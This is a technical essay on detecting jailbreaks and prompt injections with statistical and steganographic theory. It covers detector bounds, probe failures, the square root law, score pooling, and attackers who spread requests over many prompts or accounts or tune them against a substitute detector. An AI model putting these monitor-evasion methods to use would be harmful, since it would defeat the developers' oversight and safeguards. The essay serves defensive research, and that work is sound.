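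The older theory is the special case in which the task is to say whether a message has hidden content, half of all messages do, and the receiver always knows which. The best sentinel is then right with probability (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of messages with and without hidden content. The gap, again as a fraction of the receiver's benefit, is exactly 1 − TV. It is 1 under perfect security in Cachin's sense and 0 when the two distributions never overlap.

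The part of their proofs that matters for prompts is the assumption that the receiver and sentinel have matched abilities and differ only in whether they hold the key. Without a key, the gap between them is zero. A jailbreaker normally has no key to share with the model, so even the strangest-looking jailbreak hides nothing, in this sense, from a detector as capable as the model. In one of their experiments, they trained a model to signal loan decisions through the tone of its summaries. The same model without that training predicted the decisions just as accurately, at about 88%, so a capable reader could use the signal without being taught the code.

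The natural sentinel for a jailbreak is a copy of the target model. Some evidence suggests that a closely related model reads hidden content better than a stronger but less closely related one. Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in cipher and found smaller gaps with sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than with ones based on the newer GPT-5. They suggest that the difference may come from shared habits within a model family or from stricter safeguards in GPT-5, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

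### Harmful answers come from a rare set of prompts

The missing key also restricts what the attacker can send. As before, S is the set of prompts that get a harmful answer from the model. Assume for now that a given prompt always gets the same answer. An attacker who succeeds every time sends only prompts in S, so Q(S) = 1. Ordinary users send prompts in S with probability P(S).

Both of the earlier limits come from asking whether each prompt is in S. Under Q the answer is always yes, and under P it is yes with probability P(S), so

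TV ≥ Q(S) − P(S) = 1 − P(S)

and

D(Q||P) ≥ log2(1/P(S))

The attacker can meet both limits exactly by using the same wordings, in the same proportions, as ordinary users whose prompts fall in S. A single prompt then cannot distinguish the attacker from those users, but the attacker cannot match how rarely such prompts occur in ordinary traffic. If P(S) is one in 1,000, the relative entropy is at least 10.0 bits and TV is at least 0.999. If P(S) is one in 1,000,000, they are at least 19.9 bits and 0.999999.

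A small P(S) also gives the defender a guarantee that relative entropy alone can't provide. If the permitted false-alarm rate α is at least P(S), a detector that can recognise S flags every prompt in it. Otherwise, it flags a random fraction α/P(S) of them. Its recall is the same whatever Q the attacker chooses within S. If the attacker matches the distribution of ordinary users' prompts within S, no other detector can achieve higher recall at the same false-alarm rate.

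| P(S) | D(Q‖P) at least | TV at least | Guaranteed recall at α = 0.1% | Guaranteed recall at α = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.99 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 0.999 | 100% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | 0.999999 | 100% | 100% |

This calculation does not depend on how a request is disguised. A request written in cipher or placed inside a story is in S exactly when it works. An attacker can bring Q closer to P by mixing in harmless prompts, but the detector still flags each prompt that succeeds. Safety training also helps, because it removes from S every prompt the model learns to refuse.

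A flag is more useful when S is rarer. Suppose, as before, that one prompt in 100,000 comes from an attacker. Among ten million prompts, a detector of S flags all 100 from attackers. If P(S) is one in 1,000, it also flags about 10,000 from ordinary users, so only about 1% of flags are for attackers' prompts. If P(S) is one in 1,000,000, it flags only about ten from ordinary users, and about 91% of flags are for attackers' prompts. Each false alarm still comes from someone who would have received a harmful answer.

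The claim that P(S) is small needs evidence. If a developer runs the model on *n* ordinary prompts and sees no harmful answers, they can conclude with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that P(S) is below about 3/*n*. Supporting a bound of one in a million therefore takes about three million prompts, and a person or an automated grader has to judge each answer.

### Running the model to the end

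One detector can recognise S without knowing how attacks are disguised. It runs the model, withholds the answer while judging it, and releases it only if it is harmless. If the judge is correct, this detector misses no successful attack, because it runs the same weights on the same input and so decodes whatever the model can decode. Most of the computation isn't extra, since the model has to produce the answer anyway. The detector adds the work of judging and a delay, since the user has to wait for the whole answer before reading any of it.

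*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that detection depends heavily on access to the model. The attacker and the model share a secret key in one of the paper's constructions, while in another the model has a public key that is also available to the filter. In both cases, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no filter that runs in polynomial time (roughly, no practical filter) can distinguish the attacker's prompts from innocent ones. The models are contrived and cooperate with the attacker, and the proofs apply to filters outside the model. A detector that runs the model's own weights also runs the decryption, so it has access to the resulting answer even if it can't locate the key among billions of weights.

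Success then depends entirely on the judge. Ball and colleagues note that a filter on answers is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a case, in which the model held a few secret values and the filter checked whether any of them appeared in the answer. Nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the study eventually failed. Checking for known secrets is about as easy as judging gets, but a plain text search would still miss a secret that the model had spelled backwards. Dangerous advice is harder to judge because there is no list to check it against.

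### When the same prompt can get different answers

Models usually choose each token at random according to computed probabilities, so one prompt may get a refusal the first time and a harmful answer the second. Membership in S then becomes a matter of degree: each prompt has some probability of drawing a harmful answer. Let r_Q be the average of that probability over the attacker's prompts and r_P the average over ordinary ones. The data-processing inequality also covers random processing, which gives

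TV ≥ r_Q − r_P

D(Q||P) ≥ r_Q log2(r_Q / r_P) + (1 − r_Q) log2((1 − r_Q) / (1 − r_P))

When r_P is one in a million, an attacker who always succeeds faces the same minimum of 19.9 bits. The minimum drops to 9.0 bits at a 50% success rate and to 3.3 bits at 20%. An attacker can therefore look more ordinary by accepting more failures.

A detector that judges a test answer it generates itself can miss a harmful real answer, because the model's output is random. If a prompt succeeds 20% of the time, the test answer is harmless and the real one harmful in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases. Generating ten test answers reduces this to 2.1%. But the attacker can respond with a less reliable prompt. One that succeeds one time in eleven gets a harmful answer past ten test answers 3.5% of the time, and the attacker can try again.

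The remedy is to judge the answer that the user will receive. A detector could also reuse the random numbers with which the model picks its tokens, since fixing them means the prompt again determines the answer. Test answers remain useful for catching attackers whose attempts have failed so far, but they take a lot of compute. If a prompt succeeds 1% of the time, a detector needs about 300 test answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

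### Three gaps in the argument

In theory, a perfect detector therefore exists whenever S is rare and a judge can recognise harmful answers. Real detectors fall short of it for three reasons.

**Harm outside the exchange.** If a toxicologist and a poisoner send the same question, it is in S for both or for neither, and no judge of the answer can tell them apart. Other answers become harmful only in combination with something the judge doesn't see. Anwar and colleagues prove that their measure has this blind spot. They construct a message whose hidden bit is useless alone but reveals everything once the receiver learns a second, random bit, and the gap is zero until an auditor includes the second bit in the test. An attacker can similarly combine harmless-looking pieces from many conversations. Some answers are hard to judge even when the judge sees all of them. Ball and colleagues give the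 example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain clients. They also prove that there are models and standards of harm for which no efficient filter can tell harmful answers from safe ones, even if it has more computing power than the model.

A probe can only use computation that the model has already done. If the model needs several paragraphs of written reasoning to decode a request, the activations at the end of the prompt may not yet represent the request in a form a small probe can use. Reading activations during the answer helps, but delays the decision. A weak observer's own limits can also look like concealment. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a noisy yes-or-no signal with nothing hidden in it. A sensible receiver reads it correctly 69% of the time, while a sentinel that always gives the same reply is right 50% of the time, so the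 gap between them is positive. Similarly, a jailbreak that fools a small probe may be just as open to any reader with more capacity. Ball and colleagues deliberately exploit this difference in capacity with time-lock puzzles, which take a set amount of computation to solve.

A trained probe can miss information that the activations contain. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's activations with fixed word vectors, which ignore the rest of the sentence. They assumed that the activations identify the word, so a perfect probe would do at least as well with the activations as with the word vectors. Yet in six of eleven languages, their trained probes predicted parts of speech slightly less well from the activations. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 bits with the word vectors. Training on a limited set of examples had failed to extract the missing information.

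A detector can also learn the wrong distinction in training. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested five internal signals on prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in a document or web page the model reads. They sorted 2,000 attacks on each of two models by whether the model had obeyed. PIShield, a linear classifier that reads the last token's activations at one layer, had learned to tell prompts with planted instructions from clean ones. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it ranked a failed attack above a harmless prompt 89.8% of the time, but a successful attack only 63.7% of the time. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's own instruction, did the reverse, scoring 69.1% on failed attacks and 94.9% on successful ones. Both patterns also appeared on the second model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it.

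A defender who wants to recognise S needs a signal that tracks success, but PIShield mostly picked out attacks that the model had already resisted. The comparison is limited because Gupta and Tembey adapted the methods to a common prompt format and the attackers never saw a detector's scores. Labels for success may also be harder to learn from. In an earlier study that Gupta and Tembey cite, probes on Qwen3-8B ranked pairs correctly 96% to 98% of the time when detecting whether an injection was present, and 83% to 89% of the time when predicting whether it would work. Even a high score for presence can come from a shortcut. Gupta and Tembey cite work in which probes had learned to recognise a prompt's source dataset or its length.

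## How much fits in one long prompt

A long prompt gives an attacker more room to hide a request, but it also gives the detector more text to examine. If the attacker can imitate ordinary prompts perfectly, the amount they can safely hide grows in proportion to the prompt's length. If the imitation is imperfect, that amount grows only with the square root of the length, so a prompt a hundred times longer can safely hide about ten times as much. Theorists proved both results for simple cover data, such as strings of random symbols, so the results apply to prompts only by analogy.

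### Perfect imitation

*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2008) gives a method that can be carried out by hand. Suppose a source produces letters independently, with fixed but unknown frequencies. Alice takes the letters two at a time. The pairs *ab* and *ba* are equally likely whatever the frequencies are, so she sends a pair in alphabetical order for a 0 and in reverse order for a 1. If the letters match, she sends them unchanged and hides nothing. Her letters have exactly the same distribution as the source's, even though she doesn't know the frequencies.

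Longer blocks can hide more bits per letter. Alice can number all the rearrangements of a block and send the one whose number encodes her message. A block of 100 letters with fifty *a*s and fifty *b*s has about 2^96 arrangements, so it carries about 96 bits, whereas the pair method averages about 25. As the blocks grow, the rate approaches the source's entropy, the average information in each letter, which is the upper limit for perfectly hidden messages. Here the entropy is 1 bit per letter, so 10,000 letters can hide nearly 10,000 bits. The method also works when each letter depends on a limited number of earlier ones, provided Alice uses only rearrangements that leave the count of every short sequence unchanged.

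Wang and Moulin prove in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that the hidden message can grow linearly with the length of the cover when the sender starts from a given cover and may change it only slightly. The sender and receiver share a secret shuffling of the positions, which turns a code that preserves only the frequencies of single symbols into one that preserves the whole distribution.

Ryabko and Ryabko's method hides a message without a key, as long as the message already looks like a series of coin tosses. The warden can decode the message but can't tell it from noise. A harmful request in plain words would have to be encrypted to look that random, and the model has no secret key to decrypt it with.

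Natural language is also a difficult cover. Ryabko and Ryabko proved that for some sources, any system that hides an amount of data proportional to the cover's length must have a description that grows exponentially with that length, and they thought ordinary text was probably such a source. Alice and Bob can agree on two innocent texts that stand for 0 and 1, but hiding many bits this way would take an impossibly large collection of texts. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) describes perfect hiding as unlikely in complex covers such as digital media, because neither side knows the source perfectly. An attacker who writes prompts has a further disadvantage because the developer sees the real traffic and the attacker doesn't.

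### The square root law

Suppose an attacker replaces each of a prompt's *n* tokens with probability γ, and the replacements differ in distribution from ordinary tokens. Relative entropy is zero when γ is zero and can never be negative, so its graph is flat at that point and rises with the square of γ. For one token it is about γ²*I*/2 nats, where a nat is 1.44 bits and *I* is the Fisher information, a measure of how unusual the replacements are. If the tokens are independent, their contributions add up:

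D ≈ *n*γ²*I*/2

To keep D within a fixed budget, the attacker must shrink γ in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the expected number of replacements, *n*γ, can grow only in proportion to √*n*. With *I* = 1 and a budget of 0.1 nats, the attacker can replace about 45 tokens in 10,000, or 447 in 1,000,000. By Pinsker's inequality, any detector's false-positive and false-negative rates then add up to at least 77%.

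The Fisher information *I* depends on which tokens the attacker puts in. If *p* and *q* are a token's probabilities in ordinary text and among the replacements, *I* is the sum of (*q* − *p*)²/*p* over the vocabulary. It equals 1 when the replacements come only from words that make up half of ordinary text, in their usual proportions. When they come only from rarer words, such as a specialised vocabulary that makes up one hundredth of ordinary text, *I* is 99, and the number of permitted changes falls from 45 to four or five.

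*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) outlines a proof for random bits in which the detector counts the ones. Suppose a text has 10,000 bits, half of them ones on average, and an attacker sets 45 of them to one. The count has a standard deviation of 50, and the alterations raise it by only about 22 on average. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector catches about 0.4% of altered texts. If the attacker sets 447 bits to one, the count rises by about 224 and the detector catches about 92%. In a million bits, the standard deviation is 500, so 447 alterations are as hard to detect as 45 were in 10,000.

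In the general theorem, detectability depends on how the number of altered positions, *m*, compares with √*n*, where *n* is the length of the cover. As *n* grows, some detector becomes arbitrarily accurate if *m*/√*n* grows without limit, and every detector becomes arbitrarily inaccurate if *m*/√*n* shrinks to zero. Between these cases, *m*/√*n* approaches a constant, which Ker calls the root rate. He treats it as the true capacity because the safe payload per symbol falls towards zero as the cover grows.

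Measuring detectability per token can hide this danger. Wang and Moulin criticise a definition by Cachin under which a method is perfectly secure if the relative entropy per symbol tends to zero. With *I* = 1, an attacker who replaces 1,000 tokens in 10,000 creates a divergence of 50 nats, or 0.005 per token. One who replaces 31,600 tokens in a million creates about 500 nats, which gives the detector ten times as much total evidence even though the per-token figure falls to 0.0005.

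The independence assumption is unrealistic for text, where each word depends on the ones before it. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* proves the same law when each symbol depends on the previous one. Ker conjectures that the law also holds for a wider class of covers in which the influence of distant symbols fades exponentially. A prompt may not belong to that class, because its last sentence can refer to its first.

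Experiments on images support the law outside these simple models. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) reports tests of three hiding methods against four detectors, over many payloads and image sizes, with results close to a square root. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, still considered the law a robust rule of thumb. Vlasov (2019), in *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, pointed out that nobody had tested it in practice since 2008, although both hiding methods and detectors had improved.

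### Finding the hidden changes

Each change can carry more than one hidden bit, because the choice of where to make it also carries information. In a block of 127 positions, Alice can change one position or none, which gives 128 possibilities, or 7 bits. Codes similar to Hamming codes let Bob read those bits without seeing the original block. Bash and colleagues explain that such codes convey roughly log *n* bits per change, so the payload grows in proportion to √*n* log *n*. Choosing 45 positions out of 10,000 can convey up to about 410 bits, and choosing 447 out of a million can convey up to about 5,600.

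Bob can use these codes because he and Alice agreed on them beforehand. A language model doesn't check the parities of a prompt's words unless instructed to, and the detector could see that instruction.

The square root law also depends on the warden not knowing where to look. In the example with 10,000 random bits, a warden who knew the 45 altered positions could check whether they were all ones. The chance of that in an innocent text is about one in 35 trillion. Ker proved that the key must grow at least in proportion to the number of altered positions for the law to hold.

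A jailbreaker normally has no such key, so a detector as capable as the model could also find the meaningful parts of the prompt. The square root law therefore overestimates how much an attacker who imitates ordinary prompts imperfectly can hide, because it assumes the detector must search the whole prompt for changes that the receiver already knows how to find. That assumption may hold for a small probe that can't interpret the text as the model does.

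### Hiding in noise

Radio engineers found a parallel law for covert communication, in which Alice's signal must be so faint that the warden takes it for background noise. Bash and colleagues showed that she can send a number of bits proportional to √*n* over *n* uses of the channel, provided her signal's power falls in proportion to 1/√*n*. If she sends much more, the warden can catch her just by measuring total power, without knowing her code. The extra log *n* factor disappears because noise also affects Bob's reception, so Alice has to use part of her signal to correct errors.

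Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, give the warden much more knowledge. He has everything he could physically obtain about the public signals around Alice's, including their timing and format, and he subtracts his best estimate of them before testing what remains. Alice's payload still grows with √*n*:

payload in bits ≈ (σ₀² / σ_B²) × √(δ*n*) / ln 2

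Here σ₀² is the variance of the noise the warden can't remove, σ_B² is the variance of Bob's noise, and δ is the permitted relative entropy in nats. If the two variances are equal and δ is 0.1, Alice can send about 46 bits over 10,000 uses and 456 over a million. If the warden halves σ₀², he halves her payload. The result assumes that the noise he can't remove is Gaussian and that he knows its variance.

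The counterpart for prompts would be a detector that knows more about what ordinary users write in a given setting. That knowledge would reduce how much an attacker could hide in a prompt of any given length, but the amount would still grow with the square root of the length. The radio result doesn't prove this for text.

*Reliable Deniable Communication* (Che, Bakshi and Jaggi, 2013) showed that Alice needs no key if the warden's channel is noisier than Bob's, although her payload still grows only with √*n*. The payload can grow in proportion to *n* if the warden is uncertain about the noise level. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) showed this with a jammer that transmits noise at a randomly varying power. The warden can measure the total power very precisely, but he can't tell whether a small increase comes from Alice or the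 jammer.

Differences between ordinary users could have the same effect. Suppose the share of technical words varies from user to user with a standard deviation of one percentage point. An attacker who raises the share by half a point looks much like a user who naturally writes that way. Half a point is 50 words in 10,000 and 5,000 in a million, so the number of extra technical words an attacker can hide grows in proportion to length. This example is a new application of the radio argument, not a published result. Sobers and colleagues also mention earlier work showing that the square root law returns if the warden can measure the noise during quiet periods. A detector could similarly compare a prompt with earlier ones from the same account.

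Sobers and colleagues describe another exception. Alice can avoid the square root law by carefully selecting which parts of the cover to overwrite, even if the warden knows the cover's distribution. Like perfect imitation, this shows that the law limits only some ways of hiding.

### Combining the scores of many tokens

Many probes score every token, so a developer has to combine thousands of scores into one decision, which is called pooling. Averaging dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage in a long prompt, because the benign tokens around it pull the average down. Taking the highest score avoids this, but it ignores the combined evidence from many tokens that each look slightly suspicious.

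The examples in the table assume that benign tokens' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that harmful tokens' scores have the same spread around a higher mean, and that all scores are independent. Each rule has a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1% per prompt. The last column uses the highest average score over any 20 neighbouring tokens.

| Harmful tokens | Prompt length | Recall, average | Recall, highest score | Recall, best 20-token window |
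|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 adjacent, mean 4 | 10,000 | 1% | 91% | over 99% |
| 20 adjacent, mean 4 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 37% | over 99% |
| 20 adjacent, mean 1.5 | 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 93% |
| 500 evenly scattered, mean 1 | 10,000 | 97% | 0.8% | under 1% |

Even the highest-score rule loses some recall in the longer prompt. A million benign tokens produce more extreme scores by chance than 10,000 do, so the threshold has to rise from 5.2 to 6.0. Padding a request with innocent text helps an attacker slightly against this rule and far more against averaging. The window rule works well when the harmful tokens are close together but fails when they are scattered.

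A developer can run three rules and give each a third of the permitted false alarms. This raises the threshold for the average only from 3.09 to 3.40 standard deviations, and attackers would have to avoid all three rules at once.

Some harmful passages are too short to move the average and too weak to produce an extreme score. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, studied this problem for general signals, and one of their examples was covert communication over a few radio frequencies. Suppose a share *n*^(−*b*) of the scores is harmful, with a mean of √(2*r* ln *n*). As *n* grows, detection becomes possible only above a boundary:

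*r* > *b* − 1/2, when *b* is between 1/2 and 3/4

*r* > (1 − √(1 − *b*))², when *b* is between 3/4 and 1

Below the boundary, even the best test has error rates that add up to nearly 1. Above it, a likelihood-ratio test that knows *r* and *b* becomes almost perfect. A test that uses only the highest score works when *r* exceeds the second expression, over the whole range of *b*, so it matches the best test only when harmful tokens are very rare. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, *b* = 3/4 corresponds to 10 harmful tokens and *b* = 1/2 to 100. With 40 harmful tokens, the boundary is at a mean score of about 1.36 for the best test and 1.58 for the highest-score test. These figures come from a theorem about ever longer sequences, and reliable detection at 10,000 tokens would take stronger signals.

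Donoho and Jin also analysed a test that needs to know neither *r* nor *b*. It develops an idea of the statistician John Tukey, who told of a young psychologist proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey's "higher criticism" compares the observed share of significant results with the share expected by chance. Donoho and Jin's version does this at every level *a* up to some limit and keeps the largest discrepancy:

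HC = max over *a* of √*n* × (share significant at *a* − *a*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*))

This test succeeds everywhere above the boundary. When the signal is weak, the most informative threshold is twice the harmful tokens' mean score. Few tokens of either kind score that high, but a larger share of those that do are harmful.

Later work extends these results to other distributions. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes cases where the boundary shifts in surprising ways because the unusual scores have a different spread. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) derives the original boundary from a more general theory.

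Real token scores are not independent. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, and a harmful request can affect the activations of every token after it. Averaging could therefore work better than the table suggests, since one short passage may raise many scores. This dependence also makes thresholds harder to set, because false alarms come in clusters. Even if scores were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on prompts of 10,000 tokens would require a threshold that only one benign token in ten million exceeds. A developer therefore has to set the threshold by testing on whole benign prompts of realistic length.

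### How much an attack needs

The payload that an attack needs could be large or small compared with these limits. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved an upper bound on the length of prompt needed to make a model misbehave. They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a misbehaving one with a small weight *w*. Each sentence typical of the misbehaving component makes that component more likely to be the one in control. If the two differ by at least *d* nats per sentence, a prompt of

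(ln(1/*w*) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / *d*

sentences is enough. Here ε is how close the model's average behaviour, on a scale from −1 to 1, has to come to the worst level that the theorem assumes for the misbehaving component. Halving *w* adds only 0.7/*d* sentences, so making bad behaviour much rarer does little to lengthen the prompt.

For models in the LLaMA family, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/*w*) at 18 to 30 and *d* at 5 to 20. If ln(1/*w*) is 30, *d* is 10 and ε is 0.1, the bound is 3.4 sentences. In an experiment on Llama 2 13B chat, ln(1/*w*) divided by *d* was about 3, and the model's behaviour did deteriorate after about three sentences.

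Some common safeguards raise the bound. A fixed instruction placed before the user's text raises it in proportion to the instruction's length. Sampling many answers and keeping the best-behaved one raises it much less. With *d* = 10, choosing from 100 answers adds about half a sentence. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the attacker needs more text in total.

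These results are evidence only about 2023 models, and the experiments tested expressed attitudes such as "agreeableness", not dangerous instructions. Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues substituted a copy trained to misbehave. The theorem guarantees that some prompt of the stated length works, but a shorter one may too. It does not address a separate detector or whether the resulting answer would be accurate enough to cause harm.

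The following result about detection is a new derivation from the same model. To make the misbehaving component more likely than the well-behaved one, a prompt must be about 1/*w* times as probable under the misbehaving component. If ordinary prompts followed the well-behaved component, Markov's inequality would limit the share that meet this condition to about *w*, which is one in 66 million when ln(1/*w*) is 18. A detector that knew both components could therefore flag every such prompt with almost no false alarms, even if the prompt had only three sentences. Real prompts don't follow the well-behaved component, so the figure is not an estimate for real traffic, but it does show that a short prompt can contain overwhelming evidence.

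Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, directly altered the activations of the first few tokens and tested how many later tokens this could force to match a randomly chosen sequence. The number of forced tokens grew in proportion to the number of tokens whose activations Fort controlled. In Pythia-1.4B, controlling one token's activations could force well over 100 output tokens. Controlling each bit of output took 15 to 25 bits of activations in the Pythia models and 49 in Phi-1.

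Someone who types a prompt can't set activations directly, though Fort notes that systems which insert images or retrieved documents as activations may let an attacker do so. Fort also tried replacing ordinary input tokens in the smallest Pythia model and needed about eight for each forced output token. The models tested had between 33 million and 2.8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems. The target sequences were also random, so the results are weak evidence about forcing sensible answers.

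Fort's ratios overestimate the payload a jailbreak needs. Fort measured how much input it takes to dictate text that the model had no reason to write, but a request only has to identify content the model has already learned. An ordinary question of 15 tokens can therefore produce a 500-token answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that answer contains up to 7,800 bits. At Fort's ratio of 20 input bits per output bit, the attacker would have to control 156,000 bits, and at eight input tokens per output token, the prompt would need 4,000 carefully chosen tokens.

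An attacker could specify any one of a million harmful requests with 20 bits. Ryabko and Ryabko's method can hide that much in a few dozen letters, and even under the square root law, 20 bits can be hidden in a prompt of 10,000 tokens. Getting a model with no key to act on those bits is harder when the detector can read the same prompt.

The number of bits an attacker can hide in a prompt therefore doesn't determine how well they can hide their intent. An attacker who asks a harmful question in exactly the words an ordinary user would use hides no bits and still gets an answer. A long coded message may go unanswered even if it hides thousands of bits. Wolf and colleagues suggested that limiting prompt length could in theory act as a safeguard, but a limit strict enough to exclude a one-sentence request would also exclude most ordinary questions.

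## Spreading a request over many prompts

An attacker who can't safely fit a request into one prompt can divide it among several. A detector that judges one exchange at a time may then find nothing harmful, because the harm or the sender's purpose appears only when the exchanges are read together. The defender can combine evidence from all of a user's prompts. Researchers have studied this contest in collections of images for about twenty years, but their results apply to prompts only by analogy.

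### Pooling evidence from many covers

In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker imagined a criminal who hides data in the pictures on a computer. If the police test each picture separately, they will get many false alarms even on an innocent owner's computer, so they need one verdict on the whole collection. Ker called this kind of hiding batch steganography and the combined test pooled steganalysis. According to *Transformers for Pooled Steganalysis* (2025), pooled tests usually run a single-object detector on every item and feed the scores to a pooling function.

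The simplest pooling function is the average. Its random error over *N* covers shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, so the total a sender can safely hide grows with √*N*, as in the square root law for a single long prompt.

Suppose a detector's scores on ordinary prompts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker's prompts score 0.1 higher on average. If the detector is allowed to flag 0.1% of ordinary users, it catches 0.14% of such attackers from one prompt each, 1.8% from 100 prompts, 53% from 1,000 and over 99.9% from 4,000.

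A jailbreaker usually has one request to deliver, though, and its size doesn't grow with the number of prompts. If the request raises scores by 10 in total and the attacker can divide it evenly, pooling catches 53% of attackers who use ten prompts, 1.8% of those who use 100 and 0.3% of those who use 1,000. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2024) make the same point about images in *How to Form Bags in Batch Steganography*. Detection of a fixed-length message falls towards the false-alarm rate as the sender spreads it over more images. But few harmful requests can be divided so finely, and the attacker still has to assemble the answers.

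Ker compared three ways of pooling, each of which gives the sender a different incentive:

- Counting the scores above zero favours a sender who fills a few covers completely, because a very high score counts no more than a slightly positive one.
- Averaging makes the sender indifferent, since only the total matters.
- A likelihood-ratio test, which asks how much better a mixture of clean and altered covers explains the scores, favours thin spreading for very small payloads and concentration for larger ones.

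In experiments on 14,000 photographs, Ker measured the false-alarm rate at which each method caught half of the senders. When the hidden data took up 0.1% of the total capacity, 100 images gave no useful evidence and 1,000 gave poor evidence, but reliability improved quickly beyond that.

Averaging scores detects hidden payloads less well when innocent covers occasionally produce extreme scores. The scores in Ker's experiments had tails so heavy that their variance was infinite under the best-fitting model. In theory, the payload that can be safely hidden from averaging then grows with about the 0.62 power of *N* instead of the square root. A developer who wants to average a probe's scores over a user's history therefore has to check how often ordinary prompts score extremely high.

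### Users who differ from one another

Ker's most important warning for prompts is that small, steady errors can make pooled detectors unreliable. On the photographs in the main experiments, the detector overestimated the hidden payload by 0.018% of an image's capacity, which did no harm. On some other kinds of image the error was 0.5% or more, and the pooled detectors raised a very large number of false alarms, because a constant error of that size looks exactly like the effect of a sender hiding 0.5% of capacity in every image.

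Toxicologists would cause the same problem for a detector of dangerous chemistry questions, since their prompts score a little high year after year. In the example above, suppose each ordinary user has a personal average score, and these averages have a standard deviation of 0.1 across users. An attacker whose prompts score 0.1 too high is only one standard deviation above the typical user. With the same false-alarm rate, pooling can catch at most 1.8% of such attackers, however many prompts it combines. The earlier result that a defender can eventually detect any steady difference doesn't apply here, because it assumed that each prompt was an independent draw from the same distribution, and one user's prompts all share that user's personal average.

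Ker suggested two remedies. The warden can subtract the largest plausible error, but then can't detect small payloads. Or the warden can estimate each collection's own baseline and look for covers that stand out from it. The second remedy catches a sender who concentrates the payload but misses one who spreads it evenly. For prompts, it would catch a user whose questions suddenly change but miss an attacker who had behaved the same way from the start.

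Pooling also requires the defender to know which prompts come from the same person. An attacker with ten accounts gives the detector ten short histories instead of one long one.

### Choosing covers that the detector barely notices

A sender who has a copy of the warden's detector can do better than the square root law. In *Secure Payload Scaling For Source Adaptive Payload Allocation* (Dworetzky, Kaziakhmedov and Fridrich, 2024), the sender tests every image first and hides most data where the detector's score moves least. In collections of up to 16,000 images, the safe payload grew with about the 0.85 power of the number of images. At that rate, 100 times as many images allow about 50 times the payload, compared with 10 times under the square root law.

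*Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) explains this by the number of images that hardly affect the detector. The derivation assumes a "greedy" sender, who completely fills the *k* least sensitive of *n* images and leaves the others alone. Let *z* be the square of the amount by which filling an image shifts the warden's score. Near zero, the share of images with a value below *z* is proportional to *z*^β, where β describes the collection of images and is unrelated to the miss rate. A smaller β means that more images can be filled with almost no effect on the warden's score.

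The *i*-th least sensitive image then has a squared shift of about (*i*/*n*)^(1/β), apart from a constant. The warden's total evidence is the sum of the squared shifts over the *k* filled images, so

evidence ∝ *n* × (*k*/*n*)^(1 + 1/β)

Holding the evidence constant and solving for *k* gives

*k* ∝ *n*^(1/(1+β))

If β is 1, this is the square root law, and as β approaches 0, the payload becomes nearly proportional to *n*. For four detectors, Dworetzky and Fridrich estimated β at 0.33 to 0.47, which predicts exponents of 0.68 to 0.75. The greedy sender's measured exponents were 0.72 to 0.76. They counted a payload as "safe" even if the warden's average error rate fell to 20%, compared with 50% for guessing.

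### Practising on a substitute detector

The sender usually has to practise on a different detector from the warden's. Images that look insensitive to one may be sensitive to the other, so the sender's choices come from a wider range of the warden's scale. Dworetzky and Fridrich model this by widening the range by a factor of *n*^θ, where θ is zero if the two detectors are the same. The exponent becomes

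(1 − θ)/(1 + β)

They tested three neural networks and an older detector built on hand-designed image statistics, using collections of 16 to 4,096 images. Besides the greedy sender, they tried a more cautious one that spreads data so that most images shift the sender's own detector by the same amount. The table gives the measured exponents against two of the wardens, one using the older detector and the other using the SE-ResNet18 network.

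| Sender's detector | Warden's detector | Cautious sender | Greedy sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-ResNet18 | SE-ResNet18 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Another network | SE-ResNet18 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.62–0.70 |
| Older detector | SE-ResNet18 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Older detector | Older detector | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Any network | Older detector | 0.78–0.80 | 0.67–0.70 |

A mismatch generally lowered the payload, even for a greedy sender whose detector was better than the warden's, though a cautious sender with a better detector lost nothing. The greedy sender with a poor detector did worst, and would have been better off spreading the data evenly and accepting the square root law. Dworetzky and Fridrich advise wardens to keep their detectors secret and to build them differently from the ones senders are likely to use.

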